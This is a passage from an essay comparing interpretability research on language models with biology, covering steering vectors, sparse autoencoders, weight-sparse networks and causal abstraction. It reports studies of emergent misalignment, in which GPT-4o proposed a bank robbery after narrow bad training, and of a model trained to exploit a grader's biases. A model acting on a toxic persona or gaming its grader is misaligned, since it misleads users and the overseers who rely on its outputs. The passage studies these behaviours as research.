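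Larger models seem to be less tidy. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reviews the later research on arithmetic. One group concluded that language models add using many separate rules of thumb, while another found that they use the clock method, with the numbers arranged along a helix. Both could be right, because a large model can use several methods at once.

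### Steering a personality

Personality traits provide the most striking evidence that large models have simple controls. To make a persona vector, a method Anthropic introduced in 2025, researchers start with a plain description of a trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they collect a model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtract the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also use the vector to monitor a model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies persona vectors to openly available models because prompts alone don't reveal which behaviours a model hides.

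Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an autoencoder to study why OpenAI's GPT-4o became malicious in general after they trained it on bad advice in one narrow field. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, for instance, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery.

The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most during the bad training, and steered the model with each in turn. They identified the ten that controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly. The strongest represented a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the badly trained models behave much better. Further training on 200 examples of good behaviour was enough to undo the damage from training on insecure code.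 These results suggest that the bad training had mostly amplified something the model already contained.

### Whether the lever is the only cause

Ten features out of 2.1 million is a short list, but later evidence suggests that it is incomplete. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with one feature made 62 per cent of a model's answers malicious, compared with at most 35 per cent after bad training. Features chosen at random almost never had this effect, so the selected features do influence the behaviour.

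However, in one model three features each produced a different kind of malice, such as a wish to be worshipped or rigid views about gender roles. The features whose activity had risen most during the bad training were not the ones that steered the model best. And in two of the models, the feature that was best at making a good model malicious did not consistently repair the badly trained ones. So a feature can be enough to cause a behaviour without being the reason a model shows it.

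Lindsey and colleagues traced an example of this in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in an automated grader. One bias favored chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. That answer came mainly from features for ordinary cooking, and features for the grader's biases contributed only weakly. Yet suppressing the bias features alone changed the answer to vegetables. Someone who had tried only that intervention might have concluded that the bias features were the main cause.

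Removing a part can also make it seem less important than it is, as with redundant genes. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later one often contributed more to the output. They called this the Hydra effect, and others call it self-repair. The following year Cody Rushing and Nanda found that models also partly compensate for the loss of single attention heads, though how much varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

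Some of this compensation has a simple source. Lindsey and colleagues often saw late features that lower the score of the word a model is about to produce. Suppose one part adds 4 to a word's score, the other parts together add 6, and a late feature cuts the total by 30 per cent. The score is 7. Without the first part it is 4.2, so removing a contribution of 4 lowers the score by only 2.8, even though no spare part has taken over.

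### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues wanted to follow whole chains of causes in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its neurons with 30 million features from a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, then drew a graph for each prompt showing which features led to the answer.

In one case the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

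The state is therefore a real intermediate cause of the answer, but the graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues compare this arrangement to the feed-forward loops that Alon found in bacteria. Almost every prompt they studied involved several mechanisms working in parallel, and they describe "massive complexity" as their most consistent finding.

Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. It took the model's attention patterns as given and did not explain them. The failures on the other three-quarters are weak evidence that the model is tangled, since a better method might have worked on some of those prompts.

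### Networks with few connections

Researchers can train a new network to have simple circuits instead of looking for them in an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI to predict computer code while keeping most of their weights at zero (all but about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models). They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple tasks.

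These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. For example, the circuit for closing a quotation needs only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. In general, the model could still do a task when everything outside the task's circuit was frozen at its average value, but did much worse when the circuit itself was frozen.

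Another circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in a text of ten symbols but only 0.05 in a text of 40, so the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the size of the circuits, because it suggests that at least one mechanism in the simplified models also exists in ordinary ones.

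The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. Sparse training can therefore produce parts that can be explained separately, but normal training doesn't seem to do so at the level of single weights.

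### What the features leave out

Autoencoders also fail to capture much of what a model does. When researchers at OpenAI replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as it would have after a tenth of its training. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that about half of the error in such reconstructions could be predicted from the original activations, and that larger and smaller autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages. This is hard to explain if the only problem is having too few features.

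In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. A simple classifier that used one direction in the raw activations was nearly perfect. Classifiers built from a handful of autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. This result is stronger evidence against autoencoders than against simple structure, because the better classifier used a single direction.

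Another obstacle to explaining a whole network is that when the directions of two unrelated features overlap, the weights that serve one also connect to the other. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these accidental connections as a central problem in moving from explaining one prompt to explaining the model in general. A graph for one prompt avoids most of them because few features are active at once, but a chart of all the connections includes every one, like the charts of cell signalling that pool many tissues.

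### Taking the weights apart

Some researchers have therefore begun to break down the weights themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple parts, each of which reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one direction. The parts must add up to the original weights, and the model should need as few of them as possible for any given input.

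They also require that the unneeded parts can be removed in any combination. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary under a weaker test that only removed them together. But removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so both belong in the explanation.

The model has 67 million parameters, and the researchers split its main weights into about 10,000 working parts. The model needed an average of 205 of them, about 2 per cent, to process each word or piece of a word. Many had a recognisable function, and the researchers changed which emoticons the model predicted by editing one part by hand. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) has since reduced the computation the method needs by looking only for the parts that handle a chosen set of inputs.

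This is the most direct evidence so far that a whole language model might break down into simple parts, but the breakdown is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed or weakened the supposedly unneeded parts, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 8 to 27 per cent of its training. When a program searched briefly for the most damaging combination of unneeded parts to remove, the predictions changed moderately. When it searched eight times as long, they became almost unrelated to the original predictions. The unneeded parts are like weak causes that cancel out until something pushes them all the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues think they can reduce this weakness but may not want to eliminate it, because a description that withstood every such attack might have to include a lot of irrelevant detail.

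### What training shares with evolution

Several of the reasons for expecting simplicity in organisms don't apply to neural networks. One is that each connection uses resources. In the earlier example with two weights, a penalty for each connection favoured 1 and 0 over the tangled 0.5 and 0.5. Engineers often penalise the sum of the squares of the weights instead. That sum is 1 for the clean solution and 0.5 for the tangled one, so this penalty favours the tangled solution.

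The pressure to remove unneeded connections varies even in nature. Frank (2024), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, argues that selection is often too weak to refine every small detail of a circuit. He expects bacteria to have more finely pruned networks than animals do, because they live in larger populations, where chance interferes less with selection, and because waste does more harm to a small, fast-growing cell. If he is right, an ordinary trained network should look more like an animal cell than a bacterium, because training puts little pressure on it to remove extra connections.

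Frank also shows that a circuit doesn't need tidy wiring to work well. He connected 20 nodes at random and never adjusted the connections. A simple formula fitted to the nodes' activity could still predict a fluctuating signal, because the activity held traces of the signal's recent past. Organisms might similarly start with a random network and evolve a way to use it, producing a precise trait from sloppy parts.

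In another example, training did produce a simple quantity. Frank trained a tiny network to predict a series of numbers in which each change had about an 80 per cent chance of going in the same direction as the last, so the best strategy was to predict that the latest trend would continue. After 25,000 rounds of training, the network, which had 12 adjustable numbers, followed this strategy almost perfectly, and one of its internal values was proportional to the latest change. Frank then designed a chemical circuit that works the same way, in which two molecules follow a signal at different speeds and the gap between them shows the trend. But he had deliberately chosen the smallest network that could do the task, which left little room for a more complicated solution.

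Cells have similar bottlenecks in some places. They break down many kinds of food into about 12 common molecules, then build most of what they need from those. Frank calls this an hourglass, because many inputs and many outputs meet at a narrow waist. A language model has a waist too. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied represents each of about 50,000 words and word pieces with 768 numbers. Through superposition, those 768 numbers can hold many more than 768 features, so a narrow waist in a network doesn't guarantee a short list of causes.

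The theory that modules evolve when goals change but share subgoals applies better to neural networks, because a language model's training text constantly switches between subjects that need some of the same skills. Lindsey and colleagues found the same addition features active in very different kinds of text. They also found features that respond to an idea in any language, and these were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

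Self-control carries over least to neural networks. A network doesn't have to keep a body warm or fed, and its weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so nothing forces it to hold an internal variable steady. The closest equivalent may be that developers train a model to act as the same assistant in every conversation. A single controlling variable would be an easy way to achieve that. In the model trained to exploit a grader's biases, one feature for those biases was active in all 100 of the short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tested, whatever the subject. When they gave the model the same questions outside a conversation, the feature was active for only one. If consistency produces such controlling variables, researchers should find them more often for a model's general character than for its knowledge of particular facts.

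## Whether the structure found belongs to the system or to the method

People who expect simple causes can blame a failed search on poor methods, while people who expect a tangle can say that a successful search found only what its methods were bound to produce. Researchers have tested both objections by trying the methods on systems that people already understand or can examine completely.

### A radio and a video game chip

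The biologist Yuri Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves, a subject with about 10,000 new papers a year, and felt that researchers in his field understood less as they learned more. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined his colleagues using their methods on a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

The biologists would buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher would find that removing the long metal aerial stops the sound, and would name the aerial the Most Important Component. A rival would find a graphite object that other radios need instead. After a long dispute, a third researcher would discover the switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. The biologists could then repair a radio with one burnt part by replacing that part. They probably couldn't repair a radio whose adjustable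 parts were out of tune, because those parts would look normal and have normal connections.

Lazebnik thought biologists needed a precise, quantitative language like the engineer's circuit diagram. He also argued that a system seems complex partly because people don't understand it. For example, the inside of his radio would overwhelm most biologists but not an engineer.

A radio is an easier case than a cell, however, because it comes with an instruction manual, as Schultz (2023) points out in *mSphere of Influence*. Schultz pairs Lazebnik's essay with a paper by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who let an evolutionary program connect transistors into an oscillator. One of the resulting circuits produced its signal by picking up radio waves from nearby computers, so even a perfect diagram of the circuit would have left out one of the signal's main causes. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix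 a smartphone?*, replies to Lazebnik that biologists can edit genomes successfully without understanding organisms deeply, which is true but doesn't show whether an organism is simple.

Lazebnik's experiment was imaginary, but Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real one in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors to record the chip's activity as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal any of this.

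| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals changed nothing, 1,560 stopped every game and 385 stopped only some games | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the screen | A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | Those transistors don't directly control brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products |
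| Use one region's past to predict another's future | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | True, but the accumulator also affects the registers |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

Removing a transistor to learn what it does can mislead. Suppose one transistor matters only when the chip adds two numbers whose sum exceeds 127, and only Donkey Kong does this while starting up. Removing it would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running, so a researcher might call it the Donkey Kong transistor even though its job is arithmetic.

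People designed the chip with clean modules, and the methods mostly missed them. So if the same methods find no modules in a brain, that is only weak evidence that the brain has none. The methods also produced tuned transistors and brain-like rhythms, which would look like discoveries to anyone who didn't know the chip.

Jonas and Kording made the test harder than necessary by recording only the start of each game and using the methods without a theory to test. They suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. The researchers who studied the fly's compass had the advantage of a theory that predicted what would happen when they moved the bump. Jonas and Kording say this approach can work for a brain simple enough that someone can guess the right model.

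### Trying the methods on trained networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience's methods on trained networks, because they resemble brains more than a chip does and researchers can record and change everything in them. Nobody knows beforehand how such a network works, which Lindsay considers an advantage because people who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it. A method is therefore judged by whether its account of the network correctly predicts the result of a new experiment.

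Neuroscientists have long looked for neurons that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus, assuming that these neurons are important for recognising it. This method has done poorly in artificial networks, where several groups found that such selectivity is a much weaker guide to a network's performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and that strong selectivity can even accompany worse performance.

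In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained different recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, on the same tasks and compared them. Common measures of similarity between two networks' responses depended on design details unrelated to the task. The arrangement of the states in which activity settles was much more consistent across networks. Repeating an analysis on several systems that perform the same task can therefore help to separate structure the task requires from accidents of one system or one measure.

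### The circuits that reach a textbook

One reader of Wentworth's review of Alon's textbook objected that the book proves little about organisms in general, because textbooks include the mechanisms that researchers have managed to understand. Suppose a cell has 100 simple circuits and 900 tangled ones, and biologists work out half of the simple ones but only 1 per cent of the tangled ones. They would then understand 50 simple circuits and 9 tangled ones, and a textbook covering all 59 would make the cell look 85 per cent simple, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

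Wentworth called this a natural argument. He answered that some systems, however simple, will remain unexplained until biologists have finished their work. He also said that he had declared many systems in several fields hopelessly opaque, and had later turned out to be wrong about most of them. He therefore assumes at first that a system is unlikely to be opaque, and thinks the main evidence that it is opaque is how hard people have tried and failed to understand it.

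That is a reasonable way to treat a system nobody has studied much. But his own record is weaker evidence than it looks, because he learns he was wrong to call a system opaque if someone explains it, while nothing ever happens to confirm that he was right.

The objection applies less to the counts of repeated patterns in *E. coli*, because they cover a whole map of gene regulation rather than a few favourite circuits. But another reader pointed out that the map contains only the links biologists have found, and that loops and complicated connections are harder to detect. Missing links can mislead, as they did when modular metabolism seemed to be connected with changeable habitats, a pattern that largely disappeared once biologists had fuller maps. They less easily explain why 40 genes regulate themselves, when chance would give about one, unless biologists checked for self-regulation far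 more often than for other links.

### Many explanations for one tiny network

Even complete access to a system may not lead to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

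They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. This too had many answers, for a reason that a single neuron can illustrate. If a neuron adds its two inputs, its activity is as follows:

| Inputs | Activity | "On" if above 0.5 | "On" if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one. Méloux and colleagues accepted any reading of a neuron that fitted the activity of the neurons before and after it. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 acceptable readings each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total for one very simple task.

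The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

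The network may have 85 circuits because it has spare parts, like a cell with redundant genes. Spare parts can't explain the hundreds of readings of each circuit, because those all use the same neurons and connections and differ only in the analyst's thresholds. Choosing the smallest circuit did not settle the matter in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

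### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also start with a simple algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. The usual standard is causal abstraction, a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states that preserves the effects of interventions. Changing the network and then applying the map should give the same result as applying the map first and then making the matching change in the algorithm. Temperature meets this standard in a sealed box of gas. Once the gas has settled at 300 K, its pressure is the one the gas law gives for that temperature, however an experimenter changed the molecules' motions.

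*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a good language model completes with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other person. To test the algorithm, a researcher runs the model on another sentence, in which the first person named is the giver, and copies the activity that supposedly holds this variable into the run on the mango sentence. The variable now marks the first person as the giver, so the algorithm's answer changes to "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

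Whether a network matches an algorithm depends on what kind of map between them the researcher allows. Sutter and colleagues proved that with no restriction on the map, practically any network that does a task matches any algorithm for it. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, that each possible answer can result from some activity in each layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, which is true of text.

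If every sentence produces its own distinct activity, that activity identifies the sentence like a serial number. A complicated enough map can use it to look up the sentence and determine the giver, even if the network never does so. To imitate an intervention, the map then has to find some activity that makes the network give the required answer, and the proof's assumptions guarantee that such activity exists.

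In practice, maps of this kind work even on networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used another neural network as the map and reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex enough map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start.

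In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem. He argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, can count as running any simple program if someone labels its states in the right way. Many philosophers presumed the problem would go away if the labels also had to respect cause and effect. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger argument of this kind, because it holds despite that requirement.

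The theorem shows that a perfect match provides no evidence when the map can be arbitrarily complicated. It does not show that networks lack simple structure. Even when a match is genuine, agreement under interventions need not reveal where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes.

### Features that change with the size of the autoencoder

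Sparse autoencoders seem less open to this problem because researchers don't tell them which features to look for, though researchers do choose how many features each one may have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether that choice matters. They compared eight autoencoders for one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. The smallest had 768 features and the largest had 98,304.

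When Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction of the layer's activity, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others repeated what the smaller one already contained, often in finer detail. Some also combined several of the smaller one's features. To examine these combinations, they trained another autoencoder on the features, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

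The penalty that makes autoencoders sparse can produce such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each by its own direction, all at right angles. An autoencoder with six features describes a blue square as one unit of blue plus one unit of square, and incurs a penalty of 2. An autoencoder with nine features can give each coloured shape its own direction. The blue square then needs a single feature of strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the nine combinations in the larger autoencoder, even though the network uses six separate directions.

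Leask and colleagues doubt that bigger autoencoders will converge on one correct list of features, and they suggest choosing the size that suits the task. Autoencoders of different sizes still share many similar directions, so the features are not arbitrary. This fits better with Wimsatt's view that a system can have several real sets of parts than with the idea that the parts are artifacts of the method.

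### Restricting the map and testing it elsewhere

The obvious way to avoid the triviality theorem is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers use linear ones, which in effect require each variable in the algorithm to correspond to fixed directions in the network's activity. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the large model had learned the task, as they should if the match reflects what the model learned. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a principled reason for choosing linear maps, and there is strong evidence that networks store some information in other ways.

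Linear maps can also mislead. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that two neurons can illustrate. Suppose neuron 1 is at 1 when the giver is named second and at −1 when the giver is named first, but has no effect on the answer. Neuron 2 strongly affects the answer but stays at 0 in normal use. A researcher tests the diagonal direction halfway between them by replacing one sentence's value along it with the value from a sentence of the other type. This moves the network's state from (1, 0) to (0, −1), so neuron 2 becomes active and the answer changes. The diagonal seems both to record who the giver is and to control the answer, but no part of the network does both.

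*Parasite Features* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which linear maps combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers were looking for. With more flexible maps, the gender of a sentence's subject could seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding an imitation doesn't prove that the real variable is missing, since the network may store it in a form the map can't capture. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of linear maps replied to Makelov that an explanation found this way can still help predict and control a network. That may be enough for an engineer, but not for someone who wants a complete list of causes.

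A better check is to predict the effects of interventions unlike those used to find the explanation. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complex map on sentences with new names, it failed. The same kind of map had easily passed on new sentences with familiar names, so the strength of the check depends on how much the new cases differ from the old ones. The model of BMP signalling passed a much harder version by predicting what would happen in another type of cell and after biologists added a receptor.

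Two different explanations may agree on every test. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Having two such explanations matters less for few-factor concepts than it may seem, because if two short lists of factors both predict the effects of every intervention, a person who wants to control the system can use either.

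### Dials and switches

The philosopher James Woodward offers two ways to judge a cause that don't depend on a map. In a 2010 paper on causation in biology, he asked how stable a causal relation is, meaning how well it holds when surrounding conditions change, and how specific it is. One of his examples of specificity is a radio, where the tuning dial is a more specific cause than the on-off switch because the dial determines which of many stations a person hears, while the switch determines only whether there is any sound.

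Both criteria improve on the search for necessary parts. Taking out the switch or the dial could silence the radio, so someone who only removes parts can't tell which is which. Similarly, to make a protein, a cell needs both a gene and the enzyme that copies it, but changing the gene's sequence can produce many different proteins, while changing the amount of enzyme mostly alters how much protein there is. Pressure does well on both criteria. Its relation to temperature holds for different gases and boxes, and each temperature gives its own pressure. Losing the protein Mdm2 has a much less stable effect, because it kills a mouse embryo only if the embryo has p53.

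Stability and specificity come in degrees, though, and depend on which conditions and settings a person considers. In 2015 Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed measuring specificity as the number of bits of information that setting the cause gives about the effect. A radio dial with 16 stations, all used equally often, has a specificity of log₂ 16, or 4 bits, compared with 1 bit for a switch that is on half the time. If the dial is on one station 90 per cent of the time and the rest is split evenly among the other 15, its specificity falls to 0.86 bits, less than the switch's, even though the radio itself hasn't changed.

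### Measuring the best scale

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and his co-authors proposed in 2013 that a similar measure could identify the best scale at which to describe a system. They call it effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and sees what it does next. Then

effective information = (overall uncertainty about the next state) − (average uncertainty once the present state is known)

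If the figure is higher for a coarse-grained description than for the detailed one, the system shows what they call causal emergence.

Suppose a protein has three active shapes and one inactive shape. At each step, an active protein takes one of the three active shapes at random, possibly the one it already has, and an inactive protein stays inactive. The coarse description records only whether the protein is active.

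| | Four shapes | Active or inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Overall uncertainty about the next state | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Average uncertainty once the present state is known | 1.19 bits | 0 bits |
| Effective information | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

The coarse description is better because it leaves out the random changes of shape, which nobody can predict. Hoel gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20 degrees. The room's temperature is a better causal explanation of the reading than the exact positions of all the air molecules, since many other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

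Critics object to setting every state equally often. In the example, setting the four shapes equally often makes the protein active three-quarters of the time, while setting the two coarse states equally often makes it active half the time. The two columns therefore describe different experiments. If the protein is active three-quarters of the time in both, the coarse description also has 0.81 bits, and its advantage disappears. In 2022 Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee argued that this choice of settings does not come from the system under study, and that it isn't always clear how to intervene on the resulting macroscopic variables.

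Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, answers that an experimenter has to consider states that rarely occur. A component that has always been on would otherwise seem to have no effect. In the new version, one of the scores is

determinism − degeneracy

For a system with n states, determinism is 1 minus the average uncertainty about the next state once the present state is known, with uncertainty measured as a fraction of its maximum, log₂ n. Degeneracy is 1 minus the overall uncertainty about the next state, measured the same way. The score is determinism minus degeneracy, which is 0.41 for the four shapes and 1 for the two coarse states. Even if the protein is active three-quarters of the time in both cases, the coarse description scores 0.81. But both descriptions then carry 0.81 bits, and the coarse one scores higher only because two states can carry at most 1 bit, while four can carry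 2. It is still a matter of judgement whether this makes the coarse description a better account of the causes or just a more compact one.

The new version also drops the assumption that a system has a single best scale, and divides causal contributions among several. This seems more realistic for a cell or a brain, but someone still has to find the scales. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* that researchers must either choose a coarse-graining beforehand or search for the one that maximizes effective information. The search is very difficult in a large system because there are so many possible groupings. Fernando Rosas and colleagues have proposed a definition of causal emergence that doesn't depend on a coarse-graining, but applying their practical test to data requires a researcher to suggest a macroscopic variable first.
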